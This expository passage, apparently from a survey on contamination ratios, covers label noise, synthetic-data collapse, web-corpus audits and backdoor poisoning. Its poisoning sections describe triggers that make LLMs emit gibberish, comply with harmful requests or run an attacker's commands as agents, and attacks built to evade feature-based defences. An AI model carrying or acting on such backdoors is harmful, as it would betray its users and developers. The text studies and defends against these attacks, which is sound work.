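Some methods try to identify the outliers while the network is training, and so need a value for ε. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Latent Outlier Exposure for Anomaly Detection with Contaminated Data*, use two losses that share the same encoder. One is low for normal samples and the other is low for anomalies. For each batch, the method works as follows:

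1. Compute both losses for every sample and subtract the anomaly loss from the normal loss.
2. Treat the samples with the largest differences as anomalies. Their share of the batch is the assumed ε.
3. Take a gradient step that lowers the anomaly loss on these samples and the normal loss on the others.

A softer version gives each suspected outlier half of each loss, which limits the damage from a wrong guess. Both versions learn from the suspected outliers, which the filter discards. On some tabular datasets, this produced a better detector than training on clean data.

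Qiu and colleagues tested the method with NeuTraL AD on CIFAR-10, treating one class as normal and the others as anomalies. They measured AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random anomaly higher than a random normal image. Contamination of 10% reduced AUC from 95.7% to 91.3%. With the correct ε, the new method raised it to 94.9%, compared with 93.5% for a method that removes suspected anomalies.

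The method was then tested with wrong values of ε, the assumed contamination ratio. When ε was off by 5 percentage points, the hard version lost at most 1.4% of its performance. Both versions always did better than ignoring the contamination, and the soft version also outperformed removal when ε was off by up to 15 points.

These results are encouraging, but they come from one dataset with features from a network pretrained on ImageNet. The method can fail even with the right ratio. On video of a pedestrian walkway, the hard version did worse than training that ignored the contamination:

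| ε | Ignoring contamination | Removing suspects | Hard version | Soft version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 85.2 | 82.7 | 82.3 | 86.8 |
| 0.2 | 76.0 | 74.9 | 59.6 | 79.2 |
| 0.3 | 66.6 | 69.3 | 56.8 | 71.5 |

If the network first mistakes normal frames for anomalies, the next step pushes their scores further in the wrong direction. The same can happen on other data. With NeuTraL AD, the hard version scored below ordinary training on 4 of 30 tabular datasets and the soft version on one. This method has no theorem like the filter's, which ensures that most of the removed points are outliers. Qiu and colleagues prove only that the alternating steps converge to a local optimum.

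### Synthetic data mixed with real data

Random tokens and random labels contain little that a model could learn, but data generated by another model has regularities that may be slightly wrong. In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) analyse this case with linear regression. Real samples follow y = xᵀw₁ plus noise, while synthetic samples, which make up a share ε of the data, follow y = xᵀw₂ plus noise. Both have the same distribution of inputs x.

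With unlimited data, least squares finds a weighted average of the two rules, w₁ + ε(w₂ − w₁). If c is the average squared difference between the predictions of the two rules, the squared error on real data is

ε² · c.

More data of the same mixture can't reduce this error, an effect Dohmatob and colleagues call strong model collapse. In robust statistics, the error is a latent bias and the synthetic samples are Huber contamination. "Synthetic" here means any training data whose distribution differs from that of the real data.

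The word "collapse" can suggest more damage than the formula implies. If c = 1 and 1% of the data are synthetic, the remaining error is only 0.0001. For 1,000 coefficients and noise of variance 1, the sampling error falls to the same level at about 10 million samples. Below that size, 1% of synthetic data hardly matters, but beyond it more data brings little benefit. If half the data are synthetic (ε = 0.5), the remaining error is 0.25, and the sampling error falls to that level at about 4,000 samples.

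Giving synthetic samples less weight reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it. If half of the samples are synthetic and each counts a tenth as much as a real one, their effective share is 9% and the error falls from 0.25c to 0.008c. The error vanishes only if their effective share shrinks to zero as the dataset grows. This weighting also requires knowing which samples are synthetic.

To study the effect of model size, Dohmatob and colleagues pass the inputs through a fixed random matrix and fit a linear model to the resulting features, whose number represents the size of the network. Poor synthetic data harms larger models more, until the number of features reaches the number of samples. Beyond that point, it may harm larger models less, but increasing the size never removes the harm. They report that experiments with GPT-2 models on short stories and with small networks on handwritten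 digits support the theory. However, the theory uses random features, so its formulas don't describe how synthetic data changes learned ones.

In an earlier paper, *A Tale of Tails*, the same group (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) examined how synthetic data changes scaling laws, which predict how a model's loss falls with more data or parameters. They found several kinds of deterioration, including models that stop improving with more data and models that lose skills. Mixtures of human and synthetic data could also produce grokking, in which performance improves suddenly after a long period without progress.

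GPT-2 can tolerate random tokens because a network can recognise a context full of them and predict differently there. In the regression model, however, real and synthetic samples have the same inputs but different average outputs, so no function of x can fit both. Labelling the synthetic samples during training would remove this conflict, because the model could then learn a separate rule for each source.

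### What injected noise cannot show

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the noise. Zhang and colleagues generated their own because they considered it infeasible to collect enough genuine random noise from the web. Rolnick and colleagues explicitly assume that label errors come from a random process, not an adversary, so their results don't cover the worst case.

The contamination ratio in such an experiment also covers only the noise that the researchers added. Web text and standard image collections already contain errors, so the "0% noise" baseline has an unknown contamination ratio. If 3% of the original data are bad and added noise makes up 5% of the final dataset, the true ratio is 7.85%. The experiment measures the effect of the added noise and provides little evidence about what removing the original errors would achieve.

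An average can hide severe damage to a small part of the data. Suppose a language model's loss rises from 3.00 to 3.03. The loss may have risen by 0.03 on all the text, or by 3 on 1% of it and not at all on the rest. On that 1%, the probability of the correct next token would typically fall to a twentieth of what it was. If the affected text is in a rare language or on a specialised subject, the model may have become useless for it. Researchers would have to test each kind of text separately to detect this, and they can only test the kinds they think of.

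## Poisoning experiments and defences that inspect learned features

Poisoning experiments resemble the adversary in the theorems more closely than random noise does, because an attacker chooses the outliers to do harm. In a backdoor attack, the poisoned samples train a model to misbehave whenever an input contains a particular mark, called the trigger, and to behave normally otherwise. The attacker can usually add samples but not delete any, so the attack is Huber contamination with a carefully chosen Q.

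### Three images in three million

Models such as CLIP train an image encoder and a text encoder together, so that a photograph and its caption get similar representations. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) tested how few bad pairs can mislead such a model. They trained on 3 million captioned images from the web and added three pairs that gave one chosen photograph captions from a wrong class. In 40% of trials, the model then assigned the photograph to that class, out of 1,000 classes. With 15 million images, 15 bad pairs succeeded 20% of the time.

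A backdoor has to work on any image that carries the trigger, which here was a patch covering less than 1% of it. With 300 poisoned pairs (0.01% of the data), the attack succeeded half the time. The encoder's outputs for two unrelated images normally had a similarity of about 0.1, which rose to 0.78 when both images carried the patch. Accuracy on clean images did not fall significantly.

Carlini and Terzis then kept the number of poisoned pairs fixed and varied the dataset size. The effect of 300 pairs was the same with 50,000 samples as with 3 million, although ε fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75 pairs, the effect stayed strong up to about a million samples and then weakened.

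### A near-constant number of documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, made the same comparison on language models at a much larger scale. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double that amount. In each of these eight settings, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data. They trained each combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

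The harm they tested was gibberish: after the trigger, the model should produce random text. They measured it by the increase in perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token, and counted an increase above 50 as a success. With 100 documents, no attack succeeded. With 250, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. A poisoned document had 1,680 tokens on average, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens:

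| Model | Training tokens | ε with 250 documents | Error bound for a robust mean, σ√ε without constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 0.006σ |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 0.001σ |

The contamination ratio falls by a factor of 22 between the two rows, and the classical bound for data with variance σ² also falls, but the backdoor works equally well in both.

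The pattern also held for other harms. Souly and colleagues resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger, using poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. The attack had similar success rates in runs that had used the same number of poisoned samples. The main exception was that it needed more poisoned samples when each batch contained many of them, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate training steps to learn the behaviour. In a third experiment, they fine-tuned a chat model to comply with harmful requests followed by a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples had little effect on the attack.

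### Why the ratio stops being the right measure

What a model learns to do after a trigger depends mainly on the training documents that contain the trigger. Let p be the share of clean documents that contain it. Among all documents with the trigger, the share of poisoned ones is

ε / (ε + (1 − ε)p).

Suppose ε is 0.00016%, measured as a share of documents rather than tokens. If one clean document in a billion contains the trigger, the local ratio, meaning the poisoned share of documents that contain the trigger, is 99.9%, far above the barrier at one half. If the trigger is a common name that appears in one clean document in 10,000, the local ratio is only 1.6%.

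The local ratio explains why a tiny ε can be enough, but not why the required number of documents stays constant. To see how it can, consider a linear model with one weight for a feature that is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. Clean samples without the trigger leave this weight unchanged, and each poisoned sample moves it by about the same amount at first. After one pass through the data, the weight therefore depends on the number of poisoned samples and not on the number of clean ones.

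A deep network uses the same weights for all inputs, so training on clean data can interfere with the backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text alone, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened. They point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution of the poisoned examples by more clean text.

None of this contradicts the classical theorems. The error of a robust mean goes to zero as ε does, but a mean describes average behaviour. If one clean input in a billion contains the trigger, failing on every input with the trigger raises a model's average error by only 10⁻⁹. But the attacker can add the trigger to as many inputs as they like.

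Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, study average performance, measured by perplexity on clean text, and explicitly do not study attack success. In a smooth model, contaminating a share ε of the data moves the best parameters by a distance proportional to ε. Because the clean loss is flat at its minimum, it rises only in proportion to ε², as does the error from synthetic data in linear regression. An ε of 0.00016% would therefore raise the loss by about 3 × 10⁻¹², ignoring constants.

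In their language-model runs, which used larger ratios, the damage grew as a non-integer power of ε, and the exponent changed with model size and training time. They show that heavy-tailed data can produce such exponents if the learner limits the influence of extreme samples. When the probability of a value above t falls as t⁻³, the damage grows as ε^1.33 if data are plentiful, and as ε^0.6 if the number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of samples.

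### Follow-ups in 2026

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), unlike Souly and colleagues, tested whether a backdoor from pretraining survives post-training, the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, they poisoned only the pretraining text of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then trained each one on clean data to act as an agent that runs commands on a computer.

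At ε = 0.1%, with a trigger that was a kind of text occurring naturally on the target's machines, the largest model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test prompts. With a rare string as the trigger, it did so on 10.5%. Allowing 32 tries raises these percentages a lot, since an attack that works in 8% of independent tries would score 93%. Without the trigger, the models almost never issued the command, and they did as well as unpoisoned models on ordinary tasks.

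The poison in this experiment was 100 million tokens, about 240 times as many as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. The attack still succeeded occasionally when poison made up 0.0005% of the training data, or 500,000 tokens. Harder behaviours may therefore need more poison to instil reliably. But Hu and colleagues trained all their models on 100 billion tokens, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned tokens from that of their share of the training data.

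*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines a subtler harm, in which planted public comments make a model favour one of two named entities. In a model with 65 million parameters, the preference shifted by 3.0 percentage points at ε = 0.001%, 9.5 at 0.01% and 18.6 at 0.1%. Clean text probably mentions the same entities. If so, the local ratio is well below 1, and ε should matter more than it does for a rare trigger. After instruction tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift and the largest ones less than 15%. But larger models were more vulnerable in Hu and colleagues' experiment, so it is unclear whether they are generally more or less vulnerable than small ones.

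### Spectral signatures

The clearest transfer of robust statistics to deep networks is a defence against backdoors in image classifiers. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, apply what amounts to one round of the filter to learned features:

1. Train a network on all the data.
2. For each label, take the representations of its images from a late layer and subtract their mean.
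3. Find the direction v in which these representations vary most.
4. Score each image by the square of its component along v.
5. From each label, remove a share 1.5ε of the images, starting with the highest scores.
6. Train a new network from scratch on the remaining images.

Outliers are easier to find when a defence examines each label's images separately. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images for each of ten labels, so 250 poisoned images with the same wrong label are 0.5% of the dataset but about 5% of the images with that label.

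A smaller group of outliers adds less variance, so it has to lie farther from the clean samples to determine v. Tran and colleagues prove that v separates nearly all the outliers if the two groups' means are at least σ√(6/ε) apart, where σ² bounds the variance of each group in every direction. This distance is 11σ at ε = 0.05. It would be about 1,900σ at the ratio of 0.00016% in the largest model of Souly and colleagues. Plain text also has no labels to divide it into smaller groups.

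The defence worked well on CIFAR-10. The attacker put a small mark, such as a single coloured pixel, on images from one class and added them to the training set with another class's label. Before the defence, most of the reported attacks succeeded on 83% to 99.9% of marked test images. After one removal step, the success rate was generally within about one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data. Like the filter, the defence doesn't have to find every outlier. In the case with the most poisoned images left, 57 of 250 remained, but the attack's success rate still fell from 74% to 2%.

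The same procedure failed on the raw pixels, where a small mark adds little variance. The lengths of the learned representations didn't separate the groups well either. Tran and colleagues also could not reliably detect the poisoned images using methods that look for outliers among the gradients, such as Sever.

### SPECTRE

With fewer poisoned images, the direction of greatest variance, v, is often unrelated to the attack. Suppose the clean representations have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 0.5 in another, and 5% of the samples are outliers shifted by 5 in the second direction. The outliers raise the variance in the second direction from 0.25 to 1.4, but the variance in the first is 100, so v lies along the first direction.

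*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) corrects for this by whitening the data, or rescaling them so that the clean samples have variance 1 in every direction. In the example, this puts the outliers 10 standard deviations away and makes the variance in their direction 5.8, compared with 1 in the other. Whitening with the ordinary covariance matrix would not work, because it would give the contaminated data variance 1 in every direction, including that of the outliers.

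After training the first network, the method works as follows:

1. For the label under suspicion, project the representations onto the k directions in which they vary most.
2. Estimate the clean mean and covariance with the 2016 filter for an unknown covariance matrix, and whiten all the samples with these estimates.
3. Score each sample h by hᵀQh, where the matrix Q gives more weight to directions with a large remaining variance.
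4. Remove 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned samples, starting with the highest scores, and train a new network.

The first step is necessary because the representations have 4,096 coordinates. The covariance filter would need at least on the order of 4,096² (17 million) samples, but each label has only 5,000 images. No fixed k worked in every test. With k = 20, the defence removed 76.5% of the poisoned images on average but none in the worst case. Hayase and colleagues instead choose the k that gives the highest average score after cleaning. With this method, the defence removed 98.2% on average and 87.1% in the worst case. The sample size is still smaller than the theorem requires.

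The score that uses the matrix Q is a compromise between two simpler scores, one based on only the top direction and the other on the squared length. In one test, using only the top direction failed to remove 118 of 500 poisoned images, while the combined score removed them all. In another, using the squared length failed to remove 22 of 62, while the combined score failed to remove 5.

The next table shows how often attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded, in percent. The one-pixel attack uses a single coloured pixel. The three-pixel attack puts one of three pixels on each training image and all three on each test image, which spreads the outliers over several directions. The periodic attack adds a faint wave pattern:

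| Attack | Poisoned images | No defence | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94 | 0 | 0 |
| One pixel | 250 | 89 | 88 | 0 |
| One pixel | 125 | 63 | 83 | 0 |
| Three pixels | 500 | 99 | 97 | 0 |
| Three pixels | 250 | 91 | 37 | 0 |
| Periodic | 125 | 91 | 92 | 0 |

In the third row, the spectral signatures defence removed only clean images, and the attack became more successful. In the fifth row, it also removed no poisoned images, so the fall to 37% probably reflects chance differences between training runs. Hayase and colleagues retrained each network only once.

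SPECTRE did less well on some other pairs of classes. When the attacker added the three-pixel trigger to 125 images of dogs and labelled them as cats, SPECTRE found only one of them, and the attack succeeded on 67% of test images. Hayase and colleagues suspect that in such cases the network merges the clean and poisoned representations in earlier layers.

### What a wrong ε does

Both defences use ε to decide how many images to remove. Suppose the dataset contains 500 poisoned images, but the user assumes 125. The defence removes 188 images, so at least 312 poisoned ones remain. In these tests, 250 were usually enough to create a backdoor.

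Setting ε too high discards clean data. With an assumed ε of 10%, spectral signatures removes 750 images from each of the ten labels, or 15% of the dataset, although at most 500 of the 7,500 removed images are poisoned. SPECTRE limits this loss by first identifying the label under attack. It identified the label correctly in every test where the attack succeeded more than a third of the time.

Hayase and colleagues found that removing more images than necessary hardly changed the share of poisoned images that SPECTRE caught. But this test varied only the number removed, and SPECTRE also uses ε to estimate the covariance. If ε is too high, poisoned samples may remain in that estimate, and whitening would then partly hide them.

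### Defences for an unknown ratio

Some detectors don't take ε as an input but have another setting that may depend on it. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) uses each sample's k nearest neighbours to score how unusual its surroundings are, and flags the unusual ones. With k = 16, several of these scores were stable up to a poisoning rate of 5%. At 10%, k = 256 worked much better, because with a small k the neighbours of a poisoned sample may all be poisoned too. One score then ranked every poisoned sample as less suspicious than every clean one.

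The training loss can mislead in the same way. Networks learn random label errors late, but they often learn a backdoor early because the same pattern recurs in every poisoned sample. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports that after two epochs of fine-tuning a language model, nearly all poisoned samples had a lower loss than the clean ones. A filter that removes high-loss samples would therefore discard clean samples and keep nearly all the poisoned ones.

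*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) turns this into a defence. The defender trains a model on all the data, then in each round keeps the half of the samples with the lowest loss and trains the model to do badly on the other half. As long as the poisoned samples stay in the kept half, their share doubles each round, for example from 1% to 2% and then 4%. The resulting model has learned the backdoor very well, so the defender uses it to identify the poisoned samples and then trains a clean model on the rest.

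Trusted samples offer another way to avoid guessing ε. *SCR* (2026) reconstructs each sample's representation from those of clean reference samples, then looks for errors that point in a common direction. It does not require the poisoning rate, the trigger or the target class to be known. Across twelve attacks on three image datasets, it found more than 99.5% of the poisoned samples on average and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of the clean ones. It assumes the attack has a single target class, and some classes lost accuracy after cleaning.

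### Attacks that avoid separation

All these defences need the poisoned samples to differ measurably from the clean ones, and an attacker can try to prevent this. *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) confirms that many existing attacks leave the two groups separated in feature space, but constructs others that suppress the separation and still work. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, with the attacked class given. The defence flagged 135 images, but for most pairs of classes none of these was poisoned.

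In a comparison in *RPP* (2026), spectral signatures detected between 12.1% and 93.1% of the poisoned samples, depending on the attack. In the hardest case, the method also flagged 8.5% of the clean samples, so it did little better than chance. It still detected about 85% of the poisoned samples in two attacks designed to evade such defences, so adaptive attacks do not always succeed.

SPECTRE also gave uneven results outside its original tests. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) applied it to attacks on distilled datasets, which compress a training set into a few synthetic images. SPECTRE separated the poisoned samples on one image dataset, but its accuracy never exceeded 50% on another.

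### The circularity problem

These defences inspect features that a network learned from the poisoned data. This partly helps them, because the trigger predicts the attacker's label perfectly. Training therefore strongly favours amplifying the trigger, and a mark that is invisible in the raw pixels becomes a large shift in the representation. But the defences can find the backdoor only after the network has learned it.

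But the attacker then also influences the measurements the defence relies on, including the representations of the clean images. Tran and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the network's architecture and training method. Such an attacker can train copies of the network and choose poisoned samples that work without standing out. The theorem behind SPECTRE doesn't rule this out, because it only bounds the error of the estimated mean and covariance when the clean representations are normally distributed. Even a perfect estimate would not ensure that the poisoned samples lie far from the clean ones.

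*Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* gives a first theoretical justification for this kind of filtering. Its defence trains a second model from scratch on the data that pass the filter and stops training early. The paper proves, in a simplified setting, that this prevents the model from learning the backdoor when SPECTRE is the filter.

The suspect data would not influence features from an encoder trained elsewhere, but those features may also lack the signal that detectors need, because the encoder has not been trained to amplify the trigger. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) tested existing detectors on classifiers built from pretrained encoders, with 20% of the images in the target class poisoned. None found enough of the poisoned images to produce a clean classifier. The paper notes that almost all such detectors are designed for users who train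 the whole network on the suspect data.

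## Contamination measured in real training data

In poisoning and noise experiments, researchers know how many outliers there are because they plant them. To estimate the number in a real dataset, they have to define what counts as an outlier and then search for them, and the definition can affect the estimate as much as the search does.

### Wrong labels in benchmarks

One of the most thorough audits covers RVL-CDIP, a set of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies. Researchers use it to train and test document classifiers. Each page has one of 16 labels, such as "letter", "memo" or "budget", but the dataset's creators never published definitions of them. For *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) wrote their own definitions, and seven student volunteers spent about two years checking every page against them. They found that 10.5% of the labels were wrong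 and that about half of the mislabelled pages fit none of the 16 labels.

Some of these errors depend on how Larson and Leach defined the categories. Scanned cheques, for example, appeared among both budgets and invoices. Cheques were more common among the budgets, so the pair's new definitions included them there, and every cheque labelled "invoice" counted as an error.

Definitions also help explain why estimates for ImageNet, a photograph benchmark, differ so much. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten benchmarks and showed flagged samples to five crowdworkers each. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. The error rates ranged from 0.15% for handwritten digits to 10.1% for doodles, and ImageNet's was 5.8%. But experts then checked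 ImageNet photographs that the algorithm had not flagged and found problems with 16% of them. Since 89% of the photographs were unflagged, this adds about 14 percentage points, for a total near 20%.

In 2026, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabelled the same 50,000 photographs in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* and found about 12% of the original labels incorrect. The experts in 2021 had also counted as errors photographs in which a second label applied as well as the given one. Without these, their figures imply an error rate of about 9%. Whether to count them matters because a third of the photographs show objects from more than one class.

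Selecting difficult samples raises the share of wrong labels. ImageNet-Hard is a benchmark of photographs that image classifiers tend to get wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) compared part of it with the new annotations and found that 32% of the photographs had no correct label. The benchmark's creators had estimated 14.7%. Two AI models used as judges flagged 17% of the photographs but caught only 40% of the real errors.

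Even with the same photographs and annotators, ε depends on how one combines the answers. Three people labelled each image in CIFAR-10N. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) gives an error rate of 9% for the version that uses the majority's answer and 40% for the version that uses a wrong answer whenever there is one. Labels taken from the web can be wrong just as often. About 40% of the labels in Clothing-1M are wrong, and the same paper lists an error rate of 18.5% for Food-101N, a set of food photographs.

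### Text from the web

Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021), in *Quality at a Glance*, recruited 51 volunteers to read about 100 lines from each of 205 corpora in five public collections, two of single-language text and three of sentences paired with translations. In 87 corpora, fewer than half of the lines were usable, and in 15, none were correct. The volunteers deliberately included the smallest languages, so these counts don't describe a typical corpus. The largest languages are usually the cleanest, so overall averages understate the problem. In mC4, a collection of web text in 101 languages, 72% of the lines were correct when the audited languages were weighted equally, but 93% when they were weighted by size.

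Katz, Goldman and colleagues (2026) examined the Yiddish part of mC4 in *MameLoshnLM*. Only 42% of its pages came from known Yiddish sources. Another 30% appeared to be machine translations, and 22% were in Hebrew, which uses the same script.

Newer collections still have such gaps. For HPLT 3.0, Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025) asked native or fluent speakers to inspect random documents in 23 languages, on average 348 per language. Hardly any documents were in the wrong language, except in a few parts of the collection, such as the Bosnian one, which is mostly Serbian. The two languages are so similar that some users may not mind. Judgements of style were much less reliable. Of two people who read Czech documents, one marked 34% as unnatural and the other 1%.

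One source of contamination can be counted exactly even when the total is uncertain. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) had an AI agent search 26.5 million Slovak documents that had already passed a quality filter. It found 1.4 million pages from a single machine-generated content farm. These pages are long, so they make up 5.3% of the documents but 12.3% of the words. As a control, a native speaker read 25 random documents and judged two of them defective. This gives an estimated defect rate of 8% for the whole corpus, but the confidence interval extends to 25%.

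Some corpora can't be divided neatly into good and bad documents. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a corpus of old Polish texts in which scanning errors corrupt about 1.6% of the words. Even in the worst document, only 21% of the words look suspicious. ε is therefore about 1.6% if we count corrupted words, zero if we count documents that are mostly noise, and over half if we count documents with at least one error.

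Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. They used detectors and corrected for the detectors' errors. As a simplified example, suppose a detector flags 80% of texts known to come from AI and 3% of pages from before 2022, when there was hardly any AI text. If it flags 21.5% of today's pages, the true share p satisfies 0.80p + 0.03(1 − p) = 0.215, so p ≈ 0.24. Visokay and colleagues let the error rates vary with factors such as language and type of site.

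The table shows how much the ratio can differ within one collection:

| Collection | What counts as an outlier | A clean part | The most contaminated part |
|---|---|---|---|
| RVL-CDIP | Page with a wrong label | Résumés, 1.5% | Letters, 31% |
| HPLT 3.0 | Document in the wrong language | English, 0–1% | Bosnian, 66–75% |
| Crawlable web, August 2026 | Page with AI-generated text | Most central sites, 12% | Least central sites, 28% |

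### Images with captions

Even captions that people wrote for a dataset contain errors. *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing* (2026) used an AI model to judge image-caption pairs from COCO, a standard collection. The model marked 57 of 500 original captions (11%) as wrong. It also rejected 497 of 500 randomly assigned captions, so it rarely misses an obvious mismatch. That test doesn't show how many of the 57 rejections were justified.

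Web collections are harder to assess. According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), raw web pairs often include captions that don't match the image, boilerplate, spam, duplicates and unsafe content. LAION-400M consists of 400 million pairs whose image and caption a CLIP model rated as similar enough, so using CLIP again to measure the remaining mismatches would be circular. Many audits of such collections address other questions. For example, *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) annotates the people in all the images to study bias, and cites earlier work on hateful text and personal data.

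### Inspecting a random sample

The simplest way to estimate ε is to draw samples at random and have someone check them. If 40 of 400 samples are bad, the estimate is 10%. Its standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9/400) = 0.015, so the 95% confidence interval is 10% plus or minus about 3 percentage points. The size of the dataset hardly matters, as long as it is much larger than 400. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 3,500 samples. If none of 100 lines is correct, as in the worst corpora that Kreutzer and colleagues audited, the true share of correct lines could be as high as 3%.

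This doesn't contradict the result that the data alone cannot determine ε, because a reviewer knows things the data don't contain. For example, the reviewer may know that the folder was meant for terriers, or may recognise a wolf.

The interval accounts for sampling error but not for the reviewer's mistakes. Suppose a reviewer misses 20% of the outliers and wrongly rejects 2% of the inliers. If ε is 10%, the reviewer will reject 9.8% of the samples on average, because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel. If ε is 1%, the reviewer will reject 2.8% on average, and checking more samples won't correct this bias. Larson and Leach compared a full review with an earlier sample of 16,000 training pages. The sample had given an error rate of 8.1%, while the full review gave 9.0% by the same count, a difference that sampling error can't easily explain. They suggest that some patterns become visible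 only after a reviewer has seen many pages of the same category.

Auditors often want to stop as soon as the estimate is precise enough, but an ordinary confidence interval isn't valid if they check it repeatedly and use the result to decide when to stop. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) uses confidence sequences, which remain valid however often auditors check them. It also groups the data, for example by whether other annotators agree with a label.

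Random inspection is a poor way to find rare contamination. After investigators found links to suspected child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, the organisation behind the dataset removed 2,236 links. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) reports that the cleaned version has about 5.5 billion pairs. A random sample of a million pairs would have contained 0.4 of these links on average. The removal relied on comparing the dataset with a list of more than 16 million digital fingerprints of known illegal images and addresses.

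Deliberately poisoned documents can be just as rare, since a few hundred can be enough to create a backdoor. If they make up 0.00016% of a corpus, the chance that a random sample of 400 documents includes one is about 0.06%. A reviewer who did see one might mistake it for ordinary text.

### Estimating ε with a model

Given a clean reference sample, a network that accepts a smaller share of the contaminated data than of the clean sample provides the lower bound on ε that Blanchard, Lee and Scott derived. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2021) trains a classifier to tell the two samples apart and computes the bound from the inputs it scores as most likely to be clean. The guarantee requires the network to separate at least a small group of clean samples from the outliers, which is a practical form of irreducibility. *A Flexible Procedure for Mixture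 Proportion Estimation in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Lin, 2018) had already used a classifier to reduce the problem to one dimension.

The estimate is easier if one also has examples of the outliers. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) estimates what share ε of a set of peer reviews comes from AI. It first estimates how often each word appears in older reviews by people and in reviews that a language model wrote from the same instructions. It then chooses the ε that makes the word use in the target set most probable. This avoids classifying individual reviews but assumes that the AI reviews in the target set resemble the generated ones.

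Often no clean sample is available. *Estimating the Contamination Factor's Distribution in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Perini, Bürkner and Klami, 2022) combines the scores of several anomaly detectors to estimate a probability distribution over ε. On 22 datasets, the distribution was well calibrated, and its mean gave better alarm thresholds than several alternatives. The method assumes that outliers get high anomaly scores, so it can't count outliers that resemble clean data.

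The most common tool for wrong labels is confident learning, which Northcutt and colleagues used to flag suspicious labels. A model predicts class probabilities for samples it was not trained on. For each class, the method averages the predicted probability of that class over the samples labelled with it. If a photograph labelled "dog" gets a higher probability for "wolf" than the average for photographs labelled "wolf", it counts as a probable wolf. The method uses these counts to estimate how often each true class receives each label, and the share of mismatches is the estimate of ε. *Confident Learning* (2019) reports accurate estimates even when many labels are wrong.

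The method underestimated the share of wrong labels in the RVL-CDIP test set. Its estimates ranged from 2% to 6%, depending on the model, while the full review found 11.8%, counting unclear cases. The most accurate model gave the lowest estimate. The method probably missed errors because they follow a pattern. Of the pages that reviewers moved out of the "letter" class, 84% were memos. A model trained on many memos labelled "letter" learns to classify such memos as letters, so its predictions agree with the wrong labels.

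*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026), which estimates the share of wrong labels, ε, without any clean labels, also underestimates it more for human errors than for random ones. With evenly spread random errors, its estimates for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were 78% to 98% of the true ε. With human errors, they were 43% to 73% on CIFAR-10 and 33% to 46% on CIFAR-100. A simpler estimate, the share of labels that disagreed with the network's predictions, was within 2.6 percentage points of the true ε on CIFAR-10 after two epochs, because the network had not yet memorised the wrong labels.

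### Filters that do not estimate ε

Developers of large language models discard most of the web text they collect. They usually decide how much to keep by scoring the documents, training models on different top-scoring shares, such as 10% and 30%, and choosing the share that gives the best test results. The amount they discard is therefore not an estimate of ε.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, show that the best filtering cut-off depends on the size of the model. They trained models on 670 million tokens of raw web text and on five filtered versions of it. A filter for English kept 28% of the text, and the strictest filter kept 2.1%. For models with 15 million parameters, the unfiltered text gave worse results than most of the filtered versions, and longer training seemed unlikely to change this. For models with 330 million or more, the unfiltered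 text gave the lowest loss on three cleaner text collections after enough training. Because the best cut-off changed while the text stayed the same, it can't measure how contaminated the text is.

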